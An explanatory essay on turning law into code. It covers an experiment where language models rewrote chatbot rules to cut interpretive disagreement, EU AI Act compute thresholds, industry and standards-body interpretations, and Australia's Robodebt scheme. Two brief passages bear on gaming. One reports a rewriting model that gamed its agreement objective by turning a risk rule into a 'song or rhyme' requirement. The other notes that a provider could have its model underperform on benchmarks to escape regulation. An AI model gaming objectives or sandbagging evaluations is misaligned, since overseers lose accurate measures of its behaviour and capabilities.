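When readers interpret a rule differently, one option is to reword it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested whether language models can do this rewording, using 56 rules adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its chatbot, Claude. The task was to judge whether a chatbot's reply in a real conversation complied with a rule.

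To imitate a group of reasonable readers, the researchers had one model judge each reply 12 times, with a different instruction on how to interpret the rule each time. One instruction was to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words and another was to follow the rule's purpose. Most of the others came from the canons that courts use. If *p* is the share of the 12 readings that find the reply compliant, then

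disagreement = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 0 when all the readings agree, about 0.41 when one of the 12 dissents, and 1 when they split six to six.

A smaller model then rewrote the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The table shows the best revisions, shortened, with the average disagreement across 5,000 conversations set aside for testing.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
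|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
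| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Some of this agreement probably came from weakening the rules. Three of the five revisions replace a positive duty with a ban. For example, a duty to oppose torture became a ban on promoting it. Readers can disagree about whether a soup recipe meets the original duty, since it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly complies with the ban.

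The researchers asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. For each of the five revisions, a majority thought it had not, but the majority was narrow for the torture rule. Its average score was 0.43 on a scale from −1 (changed) to 1 (preserved), so only four or five of the seven thought the revision had preserved the meaning.

How the model learned to rewrite also mattered. The revisions in the table came from training that rewarded the model both for agreement and for staying close to the original wording. When the researchers instead showed the model some difficult conversations and kept whichever draft caused the least disagreement, the model changed "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include a "song or rhyme" that promotes good behaviour. Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but six of the seven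 people said the meaning had changed significantly, and the other was unsure.

A regulator could make the same mistake by replacing a duty to treat customers fairly with "Do not lie to customers." The new rule would produce much more agreement, but a firm that hid its fees on page 40 of a contract would comply with it.

The researchers also tried leaving the rules unchanged and giving five models the same instruction on how to interpret them. The most effective instruction reduced average disagreement from 0.81 to 0.55 on a rule about equality and from 0.64 to 0.43 on one about preferring human control. Which instruction worked best varied from rule to rule, and a few slightly increased disagreement.

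For both of those rules, the most effective instruction was to treat any list as complete. Applying it to the Copyright Act's list of matters to consider would be a legal error, because that list is open. A lawyer should therefore choose the instruction that matches how courts read the statute, even if another produces more agreement.

The researchers acknowledge that consistent judgements may still differ from what the rule's author intended. A regulator usually can't reword a statute, but it could use this method on its own guidance or on the definitions in a prompt, as long as a lawyer compares each revision with the law.

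### Sending unclear cases to people

An indicator needs three possible results: "met", "not met", and "refer" for cases that stay unclear. Referral softens the effect of a sharp threshold and lets a person consider facts missing from the data.

A program can easily refer a case when a fact is missing, but detecting doubt about what the law means is harder, and the models in the German accounting test failed to do it. A program could instead apply several defensible readings of the law, like the encoding of Italian criminal law, and refer a case if the results differ. Wattle & Pine's result depends on how the program reads "assess and address", so the program would refer its statement. The 12 instructions from the rewriting experiment could supply such readings, although the experiment did not test them for this purpose.

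This method misses mistakes that all the readings share and any view that none of them represents, such as the strict examiner's in the Thai bar exam study. A regulator should therefore also have people check a random sample of the cases the program marks as clear.

Referring unclear cases helps only if the reviewers judge them independently. Suppose a program decides 800 of 1,000 late reports and refers the 200 unclear ones. It gets 2% of the 800 wrong, which is 16 mistakes. If it had decided the other 200 too, it would have got 30% of them wrong, for a total of 76 mistakes. Reviewers who study those cases get only 10% wrong, which reduces the total to 36. But if the program shows its own suggestion and the reviewers accept it without checking in half of the referred cases, they make 40 mistakes instead of 20. The total rises to 56, which halves the benefit of referral.

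The evidence on whether reviewers correct a machine or defer to it is mixed and mostly indirect. GPT-5's explanations made the software practitioners in Nair and Anish's study both more critical and more confident. The Maastricht law students, however, readily accepted suggestions from a fellow student.

Neither study measured how often reviewers overturn a compliance program's wrong answers, which is the figure a regulator needs. The regulator could measure it by adding cases with deliberately wrong results to the reviewers' files. If reviewers corrected only 20 out of 50, their approval would mean little. The regulator could also ask reviewers to record their own answers before they see the program's.

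### Thresholds that a firm can contest

A regulator can also apply a number but let firms argue that it gives the wrong result in their case. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider has extra duties, including assessing and reducing the model's risks. A model can fall into this class by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

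That definition is too vague for a program to apply. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission's *Article 51* still contains this figure in its text as of 27 July 2026.

Developers often estimate training compute as

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

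where parameters are the values a model learns and tokens are short pieces of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens it would need about 9 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the provider can't substantiate this, the Commission must reject the argument.

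The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof for such an argument on the provider, which should submit evidence such as benchmark results and details of the model's design and training. The provider can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission considers that the model still poses risks that the provider must manage. The extra duties apply while the Commission reviews the argument. If the Commission accepts it, those duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

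A model below the threshold can also fall into the class if the Commission designates it on other grounds. The threshold therefore determines only who has to argue first, and the legal question stays open. This restores the chance, lost under a fixed cutoff, to contest what a standard means.

The guidelines treat the term "general-purpose" in a similar way. Training compute above 10²³ operations, together with the ability to generate content such as text or speech, suggests that a model is general-purpose. But a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10²⁴ operations.

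This arrangement suits AI companies, which know more about their models than the Commission does and can afford lawyers. It is much less fair to people with few resources. Robodebt in effect presumed that people owed money and left them to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The AI Act's procedure is still largely untested because the Commission only began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

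### Recording the reading and reopening it

An indicator that matches the law today may stop matching it when a court rules or Parliament amends the statute. To find which indicators a change affects, a team needs a record of where each one came from. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) points out that coding a law always maps passages of text to rules, and that this mapping implicitly explains the rules. Its method starts from a single passage, so a reviewer can trace a rule back to its source.

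If the coder has chosen between readings, the record needs to include the choice and the reasons for it, as well as a link to the right section. The link alone would be enough if coding were literal translation, which, as Burdon and colleagues note, people long assumed it was. Here is a possible entry for the modern slavery indicator.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause and version | *Modern Slavery Act 2018*, section 16(1)(d), November 2024 compilation |
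| Chosen reading | The statement must describe an action to assess the risks and an action to address them |
| Rejected reading | An action of either kind is enough |
| Reason | Courts assume that every word has a purpose, and the rejected reading ignores "and" |
| Still unsettled | Whether every statement must cover due diligence and remediation |
| Decided by | Name, role and date |
| Acceptance test | Wattle & Pine: refer, because it describes no action to assess its risks |
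| Reopen if | A court or tribunal interprets the clause, Parliament amends it, or the official guidance changes |

The record makes mistakes easier to find and correct, but the chosen interpretation can still be wrong. The record also takes work to maintain, and an outdated record can mislead a reviewer about what the program does.

Suppose a court decides the retailer's case and rejects the excuse because a deputy could have filed the report. The team would look up every indicator linked to "reasonable excuse", change the expected result of the retailer's acceptance test from "refer" to "no excuse", and rerun all the tests. The weighted score would fail, so the team would have to correct it. The team should also keep the old version to explain past results and find companies that the program wrongly excused.

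Australian coders can't ask a court to settle such questions in advance, because the country's federal courts decide only real disputes. Some corrections will therefore come only after the program has treated people wrongly.

A legal duty to revise an indicator doesn't ensure that anybody revises it in time. Under the AI Act, high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve, but the threshold of 10²⁵ operations stays fixed until it is amended. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It had also given low priority to the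 criteria for designating other models, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

A fixed timetable would make such delays less likely. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the compute threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts. Another study in the same collection proposes measuring capabilities more directly, by combining results from varied benchmarks into a simpler overall measure. This would be closer to the Act's definition, and the threshold could rise as the best models improve. But a provider could make its model do badly on the chosen benchmarks to avoid the extra duties. Providers can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas benchmarks need a model to test.

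## Who has the authority to fix an indicator's meaning?

The AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for updating the compute threshold, so it is clear who should act when the number goes out of date. Few indicators have an official author. A bank, a software firm or a ministry's programmers may choose a reading of "reasonable excuse", but they usually have no legal power to decide what the phrase means. That power belongs to the courts, and even the person who drafted the law doesn't have it. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* quotes Francis Bennion, an English authority on statutes, who says that declaring an enactment's legal meaning is "the function of the court alone".

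Regulators can't fix an indicator's meaning either. US courts used to accept a regulator's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. A regulator's reading still matters in practice, because the regulator is unlikely to fine a firm for following its guidance. But a customer may sue the same firm, and the judge may read the statute differently.

### Firms decide before courts do

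Courts decide only the disputes that people bring to them, but a firm with a vague duty has to act on the first day. Lanamäki and colleagues discuss this problem as "closure" in legal compliance, using the AI Act as their example. Organisations have to plan for a law and comply with it while its meaning is still uncertain. In practice, the meaning is settled when someone picks an interpretation and builds on it. For instance, a company that must make its AI system "appropriately" accurate has to choose a level of accuracy before it can design a test or train its staff.

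An interpretation that a firm builds into its software can stand for years before a court rules on it. Suppose many companies use the same program to assess excuses for late breach reports, and it rejects 1,000 excuses a year. If one rejection in 1,000 goes to court and the case takes three years, the program will have rejected at least 3,000 excuses before a judge rules on one. If the program is too lenient, the question may never reach a court, because a company whose excuse it accepts has no reason to sue.

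It therefore matters who chooses the first reading. The table compares four possibilities.

| Who chooses the reading | Example | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| The government | New Zealand's Better Rules project, the UK's reporting pilots | None, unless the legislature gives the code legal force |
| An industry association | ISDA's code for reporting derivatives trades | None, though firms can point to a common practice |
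| A standards body | Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act | Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply |
| A software vendor | Realta Logic's encoding of an Australian financial law | None, and the customer usually remains responsible |

### Code from the government

In New Zealand's Better Rules project, which began in 2018, policy staff, legislative drafters and programmers worked on rules together from the start instead of passing them from one group to the next. In its first report, the project team hoped for rules in text and code that have "equivalent reliance", which suggests that people could depend on the code as much as on the text. The team also acknowledged that not all rules suit a machine, and that a rule is hard to code if its drafters did not plan for coding.

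One of the project's experiments covered only part of a single statute, to keep the problem manageable. Diver finds this understandable but doubts that success there would carry over to the wider law, because a provision's meaning also depends on case law and other statutes. The project has mainly influenced how people draft. New Zealand's Parliament still enacts text, and a court would interpret that text whatever the code does.

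Practitioners debated the idea from 2018 to 2020 on a forum run by New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE. MBIE's *Archived Loomio Forum Discussions* preserves the posts without names, including a disagreement about devices that heat tobacco without burning it. One contributor pointed out that packaging law required these devices to carry warnings about smoked tobacco, while another law prohibited misleading statements. The contributor hoped that coded laws would flag such clashes automatically. Another replied that there was no logical error, because a seller could obey both laws by not selling the device. Lawmakers, this contributor added, might be content with that. A program could detect that the two requirements conflict for this product, but only lawmakers can decide whether to change them.

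Another exchange concerned French housing benefit. The amount depends partly on benefits already received, including this one, so calculating it requires the previous month's amount, then the amount for the month before that, and so on. The programmers stopped the calculation after three months, a limit that one of them called arbitrary. Several people had reviewed the code, and it had given appropriate results for three years, but the programmers had still chosen a rule that was not in the legislation. They recorded the choice, so a lawyer could at least find it and object.

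Banks regularly send the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England data on subjects such as mortgages, following long written instructions that each bank interprets for itself. At a two-week event in 2017, the two regulators and several firms turned one reporting requirement into code that could fetch the required data from a test system. Pilots with large banks followed in 2018 and 2019.

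The pilots showed that the method could work, but the regulators moved on to a broader programme that prioritised common data standards and clearer instructions, and did not replace their rulebooks with code. It makes sense to standardise the data first, because code that selects all loans to first-time buyers will return inconsistent results if one bank counts a couple as first-time buyers when either of them has never owned a home, and another only when neither has. Code from the regulator would also change who is to blame for a mistake, since a bank that ran it exactly as published could reasonably object to being fined for the result.

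### A reading shared by an industry

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required firms to report derivatives trades in great detail. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade association, coordinates a shared interpretation of these rules called Digital Regulatory Reporting. Experts from member firms agree on how to fill in each field of a report, and programmers turn the agreed interpretation into code that firms can run or compare with their own. The first version covered US rules that took effect in December 2022. ISDA has since added others, including those of the EU, the UK, Japan, Australia and Singapore.

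A shared interpretation is especially useful here because both parties to a trade may have to report it, and regulators compare the two reports. If one bank reports the original size of a loan-like contract and the other reports the amount still outstanding, the reports won't match, even if both interpretations are defensible.

But a shared reading also means shared mistakes. Suppose 20 firms each have a 10% chance of misreading a field. If they work separately, about two will get it wrong, and the regulator will probably notice because their reports differ from the rest. If all 20 adopt one reading with the same 10% chance of error, there is a 10% chance that every firm is wrong. The average number of mistaken firms is still two, but when the shared reading is wrong, all the reports match, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Discussion among experts should bring the chance of error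 below 10%, and because the reading is written down, a regulator can check it directly, which is safer than relying on agreement among the reports.

The members also have an interest in the outcome. When two readings are equally plausible, a group of reporting firms will tend to prefer the cheaper one. This matters little for the format of a date, but it would matter a lot if an association of banks decided what counts as "suspicious".

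### Standards that fill in a statute

The EU's AI Act gives considerable legal weight to interpretations written by private standards bodies. Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, are vague. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that recognised European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. Once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but then it has to make the case for compliance itself.

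The standards are very late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules themselves. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Legislators had already passed the law, but they were reluctant to apply it before the standards bodies had worked out what it meant in practice.

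The first harmonised standard did not appear until October 2026. It is EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), and it covers quality management, or how a provider organises and documents its work. The others were still in development, so providers still had no official figure or test for "appropriate" accuracy. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

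Critics object to the makeup of the bodies that write the standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes them as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Companies that will have to pass the tests are therefore helping to write them, including tests meant to protect fundamental rights. Industry engineers know things about these systems that few others do, and a committee without them might write tests that nobody could run. That is a reason to include them, but not to let them outnumber everyone else.

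Secrecy makes the problem harder to assess. A civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. The European Commission had answered similar criticism earlier, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), by saying that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and that every meeting opens with a reminder of the code of conduct that contains it. That reminder does little to help an outsider learn why the participants chose one error rate over another. In November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around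 development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that it can interpret them. But someone who believes a standard requires less than the Act does would have to find the shortfall in a technical document, usually without a record of the committee's reasons.

### A reading chosen by a vendor

When Burdon and colleagues encoded Australia's law on financial products, the software firm Realta Logic decided what the ambiguous passages meant. A vendor has to resolve such ambiguities to have a product to sell, and its customers may never learn that other readings were possible.

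The vendor's purpose also affects the result. In a later project, members of the same research team encoded Australia's ePayments Code, a voluntary code of conduct for card and other electronic payments. Huggins, Witt and Burdon (2024) report in *Digital Distortions arising when Encoding Regulation* that the encoding worked mainly for its original purpose of informing consumers, and that other uses would require emphasising different features. They compare this with maps, which also leave things out according to who will use them. After a disputed payment, a bank might want software that identifies the least it must do, while a customer wants to know the most they can claim. Two vendors could serve these users with honest encodings that emphasise different parts of the same code.

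Firms generally can't escape responsibility by blaming their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The vendor may be liable too. That same year, a US federal court let a claim proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. If such claims succeed, vendors will have a stronger reason to check their readings of a standard with a lawyer. They may also have a reason to keep those readings secret, since a published one is easier to challenge.

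### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-known case of a government encoding in software an interpretation of the law that had no legal basis. It was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. If the income people had reported to the welfare agency didn't match their tax records, the agency asked them to explain. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the program used their average income instead.

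The debts could be large even when the person owed nothing. The student's income averaged A$500 a fortnight, although she earned nothing while on benefits. Suppose a simplified benefit system lets recipients keep their full payment until they earn A$150 a fortnight, then takes away 50 cents for every further dollar. The program would calculate that she had been overpaid A$175 in each of 13 fortnights, giving her a debt of A$2,275 when she owed nothing.

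The program did what its designers intended, but they had misread the *Social Security Act 1991*. As Huggins and colleagues explain, the Act sets conditions that the government must establish before it raises a debt, and earlier cases required strong evidence for them. An annual average is weak evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, especially if their work is irregular, as it is for many people on benefits. The average is correct for someone with steady earnings, but the agency could not know that without more evidence. To fix this, the agency would have had to obtain payslips or bank records itself, which takes staff time that the scheme was designed to save.

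People with legal authority had said early on that averaging did not fit the legislation. Lawyers in the government's own social services department advised this in 2014, before the scheme began, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions set aside individual debts for the same reason. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind. Each ruling helped one person, and the program kept using averaging for everyone else.

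The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded the case in November 2019. The court noted in its order that the averaged income was not "probative material", meaning it did not prove the debt. By then the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

Most of the A$1.8 billion class action settlement was refunded and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and described how officials had disregarded or withheld legal advice. The commission's evidence led to a second settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt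 victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The article puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that some of the people affected went without food and some died by suicide.

### Can people still argue with the code?

Diver wrote the chapter as part of COHUBICOL, a European research project on how computing affects the protection that law gives people. Diver's main objection to executable rules is that they take effect immediately. A written rule does nothing until somebody applies it, so people have time to argue about what it means, point out that it conflicts with another rule, or ask for an exception. With code, the coder has settled these questions in advance, including whether anybody can ask a person to step in. Diver thinks this gives too much power to whoever writes the rules, since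 they also interpret them and decide when an exception is possible.

One of Diver's examples is Universal Credit, the UK's main welfare benefit. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the benefit's digital system departed from the legislation in places. It also found that the system prevented staff from using informal solutions they might once have used, such as accepting a claim early when that was fair. The charity thought better design could have avoided some of these problems.

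A court's ruling would not fully solve the problem either, because judges who find a coded rule wrong explain why in ordinary language, and a programmer then has to interpret the judgment to change the code. Diver concludes that code should never have legal force of its own. Diver is much more favourable to code that helps drafters find contradictions or broken cross-references before a law passes, because the result is still a text that people can dispute.

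Another risk is that lawmakers will avoid whatever is hard to code. Denmark already encourages legislators to use simple rules and unambiguous terms so that agencies can automate more decisions. This makes the law more predictable, but a legislator who follows the advice too readily might drop "reasonable excuse" from a bill, leaving a company whose only trained employee is in hospital without that defence.

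Advocates of rules as code reply that most of them are attempting something less ambitious than their critics assume. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter, says the aim is not to automate legal decisions. He distinguishes what an Act says, which code can help a reader follow, from what it means for a person's rights. In New Zealand, Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes argue that code is one interpretation of the law, not a translation of it. On this view, a published encoding is like a lawyer's written opinion. It may be wrong, but anyone can read it, test it on awkward cases and propose a better one.

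Diver accepts that code is an interpretation but points out that people don't experience it as one. A lawyer's letter leaves room for a second opinion, while a website that displays "You owe A$2,275" looks like a decision. The legal scholar Andrew Le Sueur starts from the same observation but concludes that an app that in effect regulates people's relationship with the state should come under democratic control, as other legislation does. That would subject the code to scrutiny before it harms anyone, but it would also give the code some of the authority that Diver wants to keep from it.

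Robodebt partly supports both sides. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies let independent experts see the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, which is close to what the advocates propose. A welfare lawyer who had seen the averaging step in 2015 could have identified the legal problem in an afternoon. But publication would not have been enough. The government's own lawyers and the tribunal had already identified the problem, and the program kept running because nothing obliged the agency to change it after losing a case. An agency that automates a legal interpretation should therefore be required either to appeal an adverse ruling or to apply it to everyone in the same position.
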